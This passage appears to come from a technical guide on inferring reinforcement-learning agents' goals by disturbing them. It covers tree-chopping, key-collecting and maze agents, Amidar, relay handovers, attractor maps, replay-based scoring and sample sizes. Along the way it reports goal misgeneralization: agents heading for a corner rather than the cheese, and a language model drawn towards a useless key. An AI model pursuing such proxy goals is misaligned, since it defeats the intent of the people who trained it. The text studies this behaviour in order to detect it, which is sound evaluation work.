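max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log 11).

This is about 24% with six trees standing and about 9% with one. With none it is one in a million, so an agent that chops down every tree will earn almost nothing for a very long time.

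This game has no episodes, and the agent never stops learning. As it got better at chopping trees, it cleared most of the 256 copies of the grid it was playing on, and its reward collapsed. Eventually it learned to chop less, and the grids then usually had six to nine trees. Shah and colleagues show one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern in others.

They also measured how eagerly the agent chopped at each number of trees. They placed *n* trees on the grid and replaced each one as soon as the agent felled it, so that *n* never changed. They then compared the agent's reward ρ with that of a random policy and of a greedy policy that always goes for trees:

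affinity = (ρ_agent − ρ_random) / (ρ_greedy − ρ_random).

An affinity of 0 means the agent chops no more than a random policy would, and 1 means it chops as much as the greedy policy. Late in training, the affinity was close to 0 with one to six trees and rose sharply at seven.

The agent chops trees when there are many and holds back when there are few, letting new trees bring the number up again. It can only lower the number itself, like an air conditioner that cools a room but relies on warm weather to heat it. A random policy would leave the grid nearly full and a greedy one would leave it bare, so the steady number depends on how the agent varies its actions.

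Shah and colleagues held the number of trees fixed during this measurement, so it shows how the agent responds to each number but not whether it would restore that number after a disturbance. To test this, an experimenter could let trees grow back normally, remove three from a grid with eight, and watch whether the agent stops chopping until they return. Adding trees to a grid with six should make the agent start chopping again.

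### Taking a key away

An experimenter could look for a target number of keys in the same way. Langosco and colleagues changed the ratio of keys to chests only before the episode, and did not report changing the agent's keys while it was acting. The experiment below is a proposal and has no results.

The experimenter pauses the game when the agent holds two keys, with three more keys and two chests left in the maze. The keys should lie in side passages, so that the agent doesn't step on them by accident, and the chests should be farther away than the keys. The experimenter then makes one change and counts the keys that the agent picks up before it next opens a chest. Three candidates predict different counts:

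| What the agent does | No change | One held key removed | One key added to the maze | One chest added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects every key in sight | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Keeps two keys | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps as many keys as there are chests left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing a held key is the disturbance that tests for restoration. An agent with a target of two keys fetches one more and stops, so it ends up with two, as it would have without the disturbance. An agent that collects every key picks up the same three keys whether or not it has lost one, so after a loss it ends up with four instead of five. It never makes up the loss, just as an agent with a direction but no reference state never makes up its lag.

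The last column tests whether an agent collects keys only to open chests or keeps a fixed number of them. When a chest appears, the first kind of agent should fetch another key, while one that always keeps two should not. Langosco and colleagues describe behaviour that suggests their agent would act as in the top row, but they didn't design their test mazes to show whether it had a target number of keys.

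An agent with a target of ten keys would also pick up all three, so it could be mistaken for one that collects every key it sees. The experimenter can add more keys to see whether the agent ever stops. They can ignore any target larger than the number of keys that fit in the maze, just as they can ignore a reference position beyond the end of every CoinRun level.

The keys drawn in the top right corner complicate the experiment. The agent has no memory, so it can detect a lost key only because the picture shows one fewer. Erasing a drawn key while leaving the actual key in the inventory would therefore have the same effect on the agent's movements, at least until it touches a chest. The agent could be keeping the number of displayed keys at two, rather than the number in its inventory. The experimenter should separately count any runs in which the agent heads for the display instead of the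 maze, and could move the display to another corner to see whether the agent follows it.

The agent may also be unable to tell two keys from three. In training, it had reason to distinguish having a key from having none, because a chest is useless without a key. It had much less reason to count beyond one. The experimenter should therefore also remove a key when the agent has only one left and is on its way to a chest. If the agent turns back for another key, it responds to the loss of its last key, and its target may be "at least one key".

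If the agent never stops collecting keys, a second agent can help explain why. The experimenter would train this second agent on mazes with varying ratios of keys to chests and subtract a little reward for every key left over at the end. If the second agent learns to collect only as many keys as it needs, the picture contains enough information to stop at the right number. The original agent's failure to stop would then reflect what it learned about keys rather than a limit on what it could see.

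## Moving the agent

When the candidate variable is a position or a distance, moving the agent is the most direct way to disturb it. If an agent holds its distance to the cheese near zero, moving it five steps away raises that distance by five without changing the maze or the cheese. The move also disturbs the agent's distance to the corner and its place on a memorized route, so displacement alone can't distinguish these candidates. But it can show whether the agent returns, and where it ends up if it doesn't.

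### Ways to displace an agent

The simplest method is to force the agent to take some random actions. This needs no access to the game's internal state, and it always leaves the agent somewhere the rules allow. But random actions don't move the agent far. In a corridor where each forced action is equally likely to be a step left or right, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the starting cell after *k* actions is √*k*. That is about 3 cells after 10 actions and 4.5 after 20, so doubling the number of actions moves the agent only 41% farther. Forcing the same action *k* times moves it *k* cells if nothing is in the way.

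Another method is to let a different player, human or artificial, play part of an episode before the agent takes over. The agent may then start from a state that a competent player produced, far from any it would have reached itself. But many things will differ from its usual game at once, so if the agent fails, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure.

An experimenter who can edit the game's state can move the agent to any square without changing anything else. But this may create a situation that never arises in play, where the agent may fail for lack of practice, regardless of what goal it was pursuing.

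### Amidar

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used all of these methods on agents that had learned Amidar, an Atari game resembling Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it travels along each one. The episode ends when the player touches one of five enemies. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so a deterministic agent sees the same game in every episode.

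The study divides the states of a game into three classes:

- On-policy states are those the agent reaches, with more than some tiny probability, by following its own policy from the usual start.
- Off-policy states are those that some other policy could reach from that start, but this agent's policy does not.
- Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no policy could reach from that start.

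For example, an agent that has to move right on every step can never reach the corner directly above its starting square. If someone put it there, it could still go on to the goal.

The researchers produced off-policy states by letting play run for 100 to 900 steps and then intervening. In some trials, the agent played this opening itself, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then resumed. In others, called agent swaps, it took over from an agent with a different network or training history. For human starts, it took over from recordings of four people who had each played 30 games.

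They produced unreachable states with Intervenidar, their own version of the game, which let them edit the board. They made these edits before play began, whereas the random actions and handovers happened during play.

The agent did worst when it started in a random position or when one to four segments were already filled in. In both cases it mostly stood still and often lost without travelling along a single segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this put the agent slightly closer to completing the level.

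An agent might also stand still because the altered game is too hard. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each altered condition:

| Change made before play | Benchmark agent's reward, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| Player starts in a random position | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
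| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The same kind of network can therefore learn to play well from random positions and with segments filled in, so the original agent's failure reflects what it had learned. The last row is harder to interpret. Removing enemies should make the game safer, so the benchmark agent's low score probably reflects a problem with its training. That score doesn't show that the condition is unsolvable.

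The agent stood still instead of returning to its usual route or going to the nearest unfilled segment. A competent agent with either aim would have moved, so this looks like a capability failure and reveals little about what the agent had been pursuing.

Episodes were shorter after changes to the board than after random actions and handovers. Unreachable states may be harder than off-policy ones, but timing could also explain the difference, because a game that the agent took over at step 500 had already lasted 500 steps. Intervenidar can move the player at any step, so a fairer test would compare moving the player to a random position at step 500 with a handover at the same step.

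The researchers also trained agents that took 30 or 50 random actions at the start of every training episode. The agent trained with 50 beat the ordinary agent in every condition, and earned almost twice as much after human starts and after each kind of change to the board. Still, doubling a reward that has fallen to a tenth of normal brings it back only to a fifth. Training for longer slightly reduced the agent's reward in altered games as its ordinary score rose.

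Later researchers turned random starts into a training method. *Explore-Go* (2024) uses a similar notion of unreachable states, meaning those the agent can't reach from any of the starting states in training. Each training episode begins with a phase of pure exploration, and the agent then learns from wherever it has ended up. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that this improves performance in unreachable states, even though the agent could have reached all the extra starting states in training.

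### When position serves as memory

Displacing an agent can also change what it can infer from its position. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built a T-shaped maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal once, at the start, and has to go to the goal of that colour at the far end. The agent always observes its location. It also receives a stack of past observations, so it could keep using the signal.

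A trained agent has little need to remember the signal. It takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on, its location shows which signal it received, so it can choose the correct goal by location alone.

The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent experience, could no longer choose the correct goal. Their reward in the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as they settled on fixed routes.

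Suau and colleagues describe the problem with a notation from the study of causation. Let *L* be the agent's location. Under the trained policy π, the reward on arriving at the green goal is

*R*^π(*L* = green goal) = +1,

because the agent only goes there after a green signal. If someone else puts the agent there, the reward depends on which signal it saw:

*R*^π(do(*L* = green goal)) = ±1.

The word "do" marks a value that someone has set from outside, which is what an experimenter does by displacing an agent.

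The agent in such an episode is better described as going to whichever goal lies at the end of the path it is on. An experimenter who saw only the end of the episode might instead conclude that the agent wanted the purple goal after a green signal. To avoid this confusion, the experimenter can first push the agent backwards along its own path, which delays it but leaves the link between location and signal intact. If the agent recovers from that push but goes to the wrong goal after a push of the same size across the maze, the failure comes from breaking that link.

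Whether agents form this habit depends on their training. Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, didn't form it when the store held 100,000 steps but did when it held only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones during training also kept the PPO agents from forming the habit in this maze.

Random actions during training did not help in a second environment, a corridor with a key near the start and a door at the end. In training the agent always began beside the key, so it already had the key by the time it neared the door. In the test, it started near the door without the key. Occasional random steps would seldom have produced that situation in training, which may be why they didn't help.

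### Taking over from a stranger

In the largest study of handovers, *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control simulated robots, ten for each combination of four robots and four algorithms. The robots were a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". In the study's "relay evaluation", one agent runs the robot and another takes over partway through.

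For each agent that would run first, the researchers recorded 200 episodes, kept the 100 with the highest reward, and took five states from each episode. The agent that took over from one of these states was counted as failing if the robot fell, or the simulator otherwise ended the episode, within the next 500 steps. The original agents rarely failed when they continued from their own states, so the states were recoverable. Their failure rate serves as a reference, as the benchmark agents do in Amidar.

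The table shows how often agents failed when they took over from others trained by the same algorithm, with the original agents' own failure rates in brackets:

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% (0.9%) | 60.5% (0.6%) | 81.6% (3.9%) |
| Walker | 26.9% (0.8%) | 36.9% (0.3%) | 70.1% (0.0%) |
| Hopper | 32.6% (0.4%) | 19.8% (0.5%) | 56.5% (0.9%) |
| Ant | 2.7% (0.6%) | 10.0% (1.1%) | 3.5% (1.0%) |

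These agents differed from their predecessors only because of randomness in training. The ant is stable on four legs, so taking control of it mid-episode is fairly safe. Agents also varied widely around the averages, with a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points for SAC agents on the humanoid.

Lan and colleagues watched the robots to find out why they fell. Each agent usually kept its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, which differed between agents. After a handover, the new agent had to move the body into its own posture without falling. When agents succeeded, including those with the improved training described below, they made this change and kept running.

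This is the closest either study comes to showing restoration. Posture could be the controlled variable, with each agent having its own reference state and the handover acting as the disturbance. But the evidence comes from watching the robots, and posture may only follow from something else the agent controls, such as torso tilt. Recording the joint angles after each handover would show which quantities return to the agent's usual values, and in what order.

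An agent's value estimates don't reliably predict whether it will recover, so an experimenter has to let it play on to find out. On the humanoid, SAC agents' estimates averaged 590 in their own states. In states they took over from other SAC agents, the average was 305 where they went on to succeed and 103 where they failed. Estimates were thus lower before failures, but they were also low in many states the agents handled almost as well as their predecessors had. In Amidar, the agents consistently overestimated their future reward in off-policy and unreachable states.

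To reduce the failures, the researchers first let SAC agents begin some training episodes in states recorded from other trained agents. With 16 such agents, the failure rate on the humanoid fell from 38.0% to 13.2%. With only one, it rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent became too used to that one predecessor.

Training 16 extra agents takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried starting episodes from the agent's own earlier states. As an agent trains, its behavior changes, and it stops visiting some states that it once handled well. The method stores states that were followed by high reward over the next 50 steps. To start an episode from the store, it draws five states and picks the one with the lowest current value estimate, which is likely to be the least familiar.

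This cut the humanoid failure rate to 5.8% without extra training steps or any loss of ordinary performance. Picking a stored state at random cut it only to 19.7%, so much of the benefit came from choosing unfamiliar states. Falls remained common after the most difficult handovers. When the predecessor was trained with SA-PPO, an algorithm meant to make agents robust to errors in their observations, the failure rate dropped from 83.8% to 25.2%.

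Both studies interpreted these failures as a sign that agents had learned too narrow a range of situations, and later work has mostly agreed. *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites the relay results as evidence for the kind of habit that Suau and colleagues describe. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) measured how far a robot's gripper was from the policy's training trajectories when the policy took over, and found that the policy was reliable when the gripper started near them. Researchers who displace an agent can likewise plot its recovery against its distance from the training trajectories.

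Handovers between language models have given more mixed results. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) compared two versions of a model on household tasks carried out through text commands. One version had learned by imitating demonstrations and the other by reinforcement learning. Each acted until it was exactly two actions from success, and then both versions continued from identical copies of that state.

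In rooms not used for training, taking over from the other version seemed to make almost no difference: the reinforcement learning version finished 15 of the 16 tasks it took over and 95 of the 99 it had brought to that point itself. The gap was much wider in rooms used for training, where it finished 11 of 19 and 78 of 98. Neither comparison is precise, because there were so few handovers, and two actions after the handover leave little time for the kind of collapse seen in the humanoid.

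The same experiment shows why the reference rate matters. In the new rooms, the imitating version finished 44% of the tasks it had advanced itself, but 59% of those it took over from the other version. The other version probably left it in easier states, since having a predecessor is unlikely to have made it more capable. To separate the agent's ability from the difficulty of the state, Liu and Qian compare two agents on copies of the same state.

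A related procedure can find the earliest point from which an agent can recover. In *VH-GPO* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, a teacher takes over from a student and finds a way to finish the task. The method then hands control back at various points along the teacher's path and picks the earliest one from which the student succeeds. Picking the earliest success favours lucky runs, so the method confirms the chosen point with fresh attempts. For a maze agent, the teacher could be a program that computes the shortest path to the cheese.

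### Displacing the agent to every square

If the policy is memoryless and the maze is small, the experimenter can test every displacement. Moving the agent to a square has the same effect as starting it there, so the experimenter can put the agent on each open square, compute what the policy would do, and draw an arrow. Following the arrows from any square shows where the agent would go after being moved there.

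Mini and colleagues drew such maps, called vector fields, for the maze agent with the 5×5 training region. At each square they added up the probabilities of the actions for each direction and combined them into one arrow, with components

*x* = *p*(right) − *p*(left) and *y* = *p*(up) − *p*(down).

If the agent goes right with probability 0.7, left with 0.1, up with 0.03 and down with 0.07, and otherwise stays put, the arrow is (0.6, −0.04), which points almost straight right. A very short arrow can mean either that the agent will probably stay put or that it is equally likely to go left or right.

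These maps show how much a result can depend on how far an experimenter moves the agent. In one maze, the arrows lead to the cheese only from the squares right beside it, and from everywhere else they lead to the top centre. An experimenter who moved the agent one square away from the cheese would conclude that it seeks cheese, but moving it ten squares away would lead to the opposite conclusion. In another maze, the agent heads for the top-right corner from a square three steps from the cheese.

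Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, gives this method an exact form. The agents move on small grids and receive their own coordinates and those of a target square, so one agent can be sent to many targets. During testing, each agent always takes the action it rates highest. For a target *g*, every square *s* therefore has exactly one successor,

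*f*_g(*s*) = *T*(*s*, π_g(*s*)),

where π_g(*s*) is the action the agent takes and *T* gives the square where that action leads. The number of squares is finite, so a path that follows these arrows must eventually come back to a square it has already visited. From then on it repeats itself.

The square or loop of squares where a path ends up in this way is an attractor. It can be the target, another square where the agent stays put, or a circuit that the agent keeps going round. The basin of an attractor *A* is the set of all squares from which the agent ends up there:

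*B*_g(*A*) = {*s* : *f*_g^t(*s*) is in *A* for some *t* ≥ 0},

where *f*_g^t means following the arrows for *t* steps. If an agent is at rest on an attractor, the basin lists exactly the displacements it will undo. A push to any square inside the basin ends with the agent back where it was, and a push to any square outside ends somewhere else.

Episodes end at the target, so Dash makes it an attractor by definition, setting *f*_g(*g*) = *g*. The map therefore can't show whether the agent would stay there if the episode continued. It does show that the agent stays at every other attractor, because only the policy and the walls keep it there.

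The study mapped 7,760 combinations of agent and target, on open grids of 8×8 and 12×12 squares and on an 8×8 grid with a narrow passage. At least three-quarters of the squares led to the target in only 17% of the maps. In 54%, at least half the squares led to a single other attractor, and fewer led to the target. Most of the remaining maps were split among several attractors.

These agents trained for only 500 episodes, with a reward only on arrival, and in the main setting they reached the target from 44% of starting squares on average. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often well-trained agents have competing attractors. The maps show how misleading a small sample of starts or targets can be. One agent reached one target from every square on the grid, but for a target diagonally next to it, most squares led into a loop.

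Checking only the squares next to the target can identify many failures without drawing the whole map. On these grids an agent can enter the target only from one of these neighbours, of which there are at most four. If none of their arrows points to the target, the agent can't reach it from any other square. In the main setting, Dash flagged a target if half or fewer of its neighbours led into it. For 92% of the flagged targets, the agent reached the target from fewer than a quarter of squares, and the check flagged 93% of all such targets. The agent may still rarely reach a target that passes the check, because all the neighbours may lead into it while every more distant square leads elsewhere.

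The method assumes that the agent always takes its top-rated action. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues draw their actions at random instead, so a map of their likeliest moves can mislead. If an agent goes left with probability 0.55 and right with probability 0.45, such a map shows it always going left. For a maze in which only the agent moves, the experimenter can keep the probabilities. Let *P*(*s*, *s*′) be the total probability of the actions that lead from *s* to *s*′, and let μₜ(*s*) be the probability that the agent is at *s* on step *t*. Then

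μₜ₊₁(*s*′) = Σₛ μₜ(*s*) *P*(*s*, *s*′).

The experimenter puts all the probability on the square where the displaced agent starts, repeats this calculation for the length of an episode, and sees where the probability collects. A 25×25 maze has at most 625 squares, so this takes little computing. The square with the cheese has to count as final, as it does in the game.

Amidar has far too many states for a complete map. Each of its 88 segments is either filled or unfilled, which gives 2⁸⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁶, before counting the positions of the player and the enemies. In games like this, the experimenter has to sample displacements, as Witty and colleagues did.

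### Why an attractor doesn't identify the goal

An attractor shows where the agent returns, but not which feature of that place draws it there. Suppose every arrow in a maze leads to the top-right square. That square may be the corner of the maze, a dead end, the open square farthest from the start, and the place where the cheese usually was in training. An agent steering by any one of these features would produce the same map and the same basin, no matter how many squares the experimenter moved it to.

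To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change one feature at a time and redraw the map. For example, opening a passage beyond the square would stop it from being a dead end. Using a maze whose top-right square is not the farthest from the start would separate those two descriptions. If the attractor stays put after a change, the agent doesn't depend on that feature. If it moves, its new location helps show what the agent is following.

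Part of this is easy with Dash's agents, because the experimenter can change the target coordinates without changing the grid. If an agent ends up on the same wrong square for many different targets, the target has little effect on where it ends up. If the wrong square moves with the target, the agent is responding to the target but missing it.

Some attractors may exist only because a wall stops the agent. On these grids, an agent that tries to walk into a wall stays where it is, so a policy that always goes right has an attractor at the right-hand edge of every row. The edge makes an agent that only moves right seem to restore its position, as does the solid wall at the end of a CoinRun level. Adding columns to the right of the grid would test for this.

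## Scoring the recovery

An agent that ends up beside the cheese after a push may have corrected for the push, or the push may have made no difference to where it was going. To find out which, the experimenter needs two more runs of the same episode, one without the push and one with the push but without any correction.

### Matched runs

The undisturbed run should use the same level and random seeds as the disturbed one. This is easy in Procgen because a seed determines each level and the games are deterministic, as Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the suite. Even the enemies' seemingly random choices in the game Chaser depend on the level's seed.

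The policy may still draw its actions at random. The experimenter can give it a separate random number generator, use exactly one number per step, and start from the same seed in both runs. The runs are then identical until the disturbance, so any later difference is due to it.

Matching also makes averages more precise. Suppose the number of steps to the cheese has variance σ² with and without the disturbance, and the two numbers have correlation ρ within a pair. The variance of their difference is then

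2σ²(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between paired runs, 20 pairs are as informative as 100 runs of each kind on unrelated levels. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) demonstrates the benefit in an economic simulation and notes that pairing doesn't help when the paired outcomes are uncorrelated. Paired maze runs should correlate well, because a long maze makes both runs long.

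Both runs have to record the same quantity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, on gridworlds presented as text. Some grids had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers also ran the model on the same grids without the key, but don't report how often it crossed the square where the key had been. Without that number, it is hard to tell how much the key attracted the model.

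### The replay comparison

The third run shows what would happen if the agent made no correction. The experimenter records the actions of the undisturbed run, applies the disturbance at the same step, and replays the remaining recorded actions with the policy switched off.

In this example, a corridor has 13 cells, numbered 0 to 12, with the cheese in cell 12. In the undisturbed run, the agent starts in cell 0 and moves right 12 times. In the disturbed run, the experimenter moves it from cell 8 back to cell 2. The recording of the undisturbed run has four moves left at that point, so the replay ends in cell 6, six cells short of the cheese.

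The effect of a disturbance is easy to work out by hand in this corridor, but walls and enemies make it harder. If the experimenter moves the agent forward from cell 8 to cell 11, the first recorded move already takes it to the cheese. In CoinRun, pushing the character one cell can misplace every later jump, and the character may die. The experimenter should count such deaths separately, because a dead character's position is poor evidence of how far the disturbance would have moved it.

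A replay also works in the standard version of the Atari games, where, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), the same actions always lead to the same outcome. If a game has randomness, the experimenter also has to save and restore the state of its random number generator. If that is impossible, the average over many replays can serve as the prediction.

The replay is only one way of ignoring a push. A policy that always presses right also ignores the push, but it keeps going after the recording would have run out and reaches cell 12. It therefore seems to recover, as it does at the solid wall in CoinRun.

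### The share of error removed

A simple score compares where the agent ended up with where the replay ended up:

score = 1 − (agent's final distance from the reference state) / (replay's final distance from it).

This formula is an illustration, not an established measure for trained agents. If the replay ends 6 cells from the cheese and the agent ends at the cheese, the score is 1. An agent that ends 2 cells away scores 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67, and one that does no better than the replay scores 0. For the simple control loop used earlier for the thermostat, with gain *G*, the score is *G*/(1 + *G*), so a gain of 99 gives 0.99.

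If the replay ends at the reference state, the formula divides by zero. The disturbance is then uninformative, because a fixed sequence of moves would have ended there anyway. The experimenter should discard such trials based on the replay alone, before looking at what the agent did.

The same run can have different scores for different candidates. Suppose an agent in an open 11-by-11-cell room starts at (0, 0) and always found the cheese in the far corner, (10, 10), during training. When it reaches (5, 5), the experimenter moves it to (2, 5) and moves the cheese to (10, 4). Replaying the recorded actions, five to the right and five up, ends at (7, 10), which is 3 steps from the corner and 9 from the cheese.

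| Where the agent ends up | Score for the cheese | Score for the corner |
|---|---|---|
| At the cheese | 1 | −1 |
| In the corner | 0.33 | 1 |
| Where the replay ended | 0 | 0 |

An agent that goes to the corner scores one third for seeking cheese, only because the corner is closer to the cheese than the replay's endpoint is. Intermediate scores are therefore weak evidence for a candidate until the experimenter has scored its rivals on the same runs. If the experimenter had moved only the cheese, the replay would have ended in the corner, and the trial would have had no score for the corner.

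A small replay distance in one trial can distort the average score. Suppose the replay ends 6 cells away in two trials and 1 cell away in a third, and the agent ends 0, 0 and 3 cells away. The scores are 1, 1 and −2, which average 0. Adding up the distances across trials before dividing gives 1 − 3/13, or 0.77, which better reflects that the agent removed most of the error.

A final distance may not mean much for an agent that never arrives, such as one that follows a moving partner. Psychologists who run the test on people often compute 1 − *V*_obs/*V*_exp instead, where *V*_obs is the observed variance of the candidate variable and *V*_exp is the variance it would have without control. A replay can supply *V*_exp for a trained agent.

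### Extra steps

An agent can reach the cheese without heading for it. In the 13-cell corridor, an agent that moves left or right at random from cell 2 takes 150 steps on average to reach cell 12. Given the 500 steps that Procgen's maze game allows, it would nearly always arrive and score 1.

Counting extra steps distinguishes an agent that goes straight back from one that wanders back by chance. A program finds the shortest path from the agent's position just after the disturbance, and the experimenter subtracts its length from the number of steps the agent took. From cell 2, an agent that goes straight back takes 10 steps, none of them extra, while the random walker takes 140 on average, 130 of them extra. If an agent also wanders without a disturbance, its extra steps in the matched run show how much of the delay comes from its ordinary inefficiency.

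An experimenter could borrow a stricter rule from Arghal and colleagues, who stopped each run after 1.5 times the length of the shortest path to filter out cases in which the model was moving back and forth. Under this rule, the random walker in the corridor would have 15 steps and would rarely reach the reference state. Trials that don't reach it have no meaningful number of extra steps, so they need to be counted separately.

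### How many episodes

Langosco and colleagues saw their CoinRun agent walk through the permeable wall in all 114 cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 114 passes in a row is *p*¹¹⁴, which falls below 5% when *p* is below 0.05^(1/114), or about 0.974. The true rate is therefore above about 97%, with one-sided 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is above 95%, at the same confidence, takes only 59 successes without a failure.

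The same researchers' maze agent chose colour over shape 89% of the time in 102 trials. The usual margin of error for a proportion is

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 102) ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 percentage points either way. The range of 81% to 94% given earlier comes from Wilson's formula, which works better for rates near 100%. Halving the margin would take about four times as many trials.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If a deterministic agent repeats the same level with the same disturbance, it does the same thing every time, so 100 repeats count as one trial. The experimenter needs new levels, new disturbances or both.

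An average can also hide what the agent usually does. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten networks for each of several combinations of algorithm and Atari game, and recorded 100 games from each network. For one algorithm on the game Q\*bert, the scores formed two clusters, and the average fell between them, among the rarest scores. An average recovery score of 0.5 could likewise hide two clusters, which a histogram would show.

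### One network or many

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to a single rat and the algorithm that produced it to a subspecies. Watching one rat run a maze a thousand times gives a precise picture of that rat, but the next rat may behave differently. Agents trained with the same algorithm also differ, because their networks start from different random weights and see different training data, and watching one agent for longer doesn't show how the others behave.

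Let *B* be the standard deviation of the recovery score between networks, and *W* the standard deviation between episodes of the same network. With *m* networks and *n* episodes each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(*B*²/*m* + *W*²/(*mn*)).

Running more episodes reduces the error from variation between episodes, but not the error from variation between networks. Suppose recovery scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between networks and 0.4 between episodes of the same network. A thousand episodes of one network then give a mean score with a standard error of 0.20. Ten networks with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 0.07 with a fifth as many episodes, though training nine more networks takes far more compute than running the episodes.

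How large *B* is depends on the agent and the game. Clary and colleagues found combinations in which all ten networks had much the same spread of scores, so a few games from each could make the networks appear to differ. In Space Invaders, however, they found two clusters when they pooled the networks. The experimenter has to train at least a few networks to find out which case applies.

Langosco and colleagues say that behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several training runs, but they don't break down the 114 cases by network. The 97% bound therefore applies only to the networks they tested and may not hold for a newly trained one.

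If researchers choose the network with the clearest recovery out of ten, it will tend to do worse when tested again, because the best of ten scores is partly luck. Clary and colleagues list several remedies. The simplest is to test the chosen network again and report only the new scores.

### What a low score can mean

A low score may mean that the experimenter picked the wrong variable, but an agent that does control the variable can also score badly if it can't sense the change, has too little time, or can't cope with the new situation. It makes sense to check these possibilities before ruling out the variable.

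To check whether the agent sensed the change, the experimenter compares its observations and action probabilities with and without the change, as in the test that erases the coin from CoinRun frames. If the observations are identical, the experimenter should repeat the trial with the change visible to the agent. If the observations differ but the probabilities don't, the network may have discarded the difference.

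Whether the agent had enough time is easier to check. It needs at least as many remaining steps as the shortest path back, and a plot of its distance at each step shows whether it was still getting closer when the episode ended. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015), a paper on control systems and causal inference, points out that the test works only if the disturbance has "a magnitude and speed that the control system can handle". If the cheese jumps five cells every other step, an agent that moves one cell per step can't keep up, even if it always moves toward the cheese. If too little time or too large or fast a disturbance lowered the score, allowing more steps or making the disturbance smaller and slower should raise it.

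To check for a capability failure, the experimenter can train a benchmark agent on the disturbed levels, as Witty and colleagues did for Amidar. Even if the benchmark agent recovers, its recovery doesn't show whether the original agent is lost or is competently heading somewhere else.

Langosco and colleagues used their formal definition of goal misgeneralization to calculate the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent. They generated paths on a 20 by 20 grid with simple rules instead of training agents. Some paths went straight from a random start to the goal's former location. Others moved at random for 50 steps and followed the old route to the goal only if they crossed it. The calculated probability was 0.9999 for the first kind and about 0.07 for the second. Real agents are rarely so clear-cut, and the researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable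 in larger environments. On a small grid, though, an experimenter could apply it to an agent's actual paths after a disturbance.

The direction of an agent's mistakes can give a simpler clue. An agent that is merely lost should make mistakes in all directions. When Arghal and colleagues removed a locked door but left its key in the grid, 75% of the language model's wrong moves went towards the key. This suggests an attraction to the key as well as the goal more than general confusion, although the model made few wrong moves and the layout may have favoured some directions over others.

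If the agent does not restore the candidate variable, even though it could sense the change, had time to respond and still acts competently, the candidate is probably wrong. Scoring the same runs for other variables may suggest a better candidate, which then needs to be tested by disturbing it in new runs.

### Allowing for difficulty

The language-model study also shows how much performance can fall when the goal stays the same and only the maze gets harder. Arghal and colleagues instructed the model to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, and showed it the whole grid before every move. They used A\*, a standard search algorithm, to find the best moves from each square, and measured the percentage of the model's moves that were among them.

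The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and in wall density from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze with no loops). For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, the model ran ten times on each of ten generated grids. Averaged over sizes, the share of best moves fell from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Averaged over densities, it fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. The share also tended to be lower when the model was farther from the goal.

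These percentages measure how often the agent picks one of the best moves, so they aren't success rates. On such a grid, every other move either hits a wall or takes the agent one step farther from the goal. An agent that alternates between good moves and steps away would be right half the time but make no net progress. To reach the goal within 1.5 times the shortest path, it has to be right at least 67% of the time if its mistakes all hit walls, and at least 83% if they all lead away.

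The researchers never disturbed the model partway through a run, but an experimenter could use their method to account for difficulty. Suppose an undisturbed maze agent, 20 steps from the cheese in a dense maze, chooses the best move towards it 80% of the time. If the agent still does so 78% of the time after someone moves it to a similar position, the disturbance has had very little effect on its choices, even if its recovery score is low. Difficulty alone would not explain a drop to 40%.

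To check whether the layout itself affected performance, Arghal and colleagues also rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes all preserve the length of the shortest path. In 300 matched pairs for each change, performance did not differ significantly. This makes a strong preference for one side of the grid unlikely, though it doesn't rule out small differences. An agent trained in mazes with the cheese always at the top right could fail this check badly, and the experimenter would then know that difficulty wasn't the reason.

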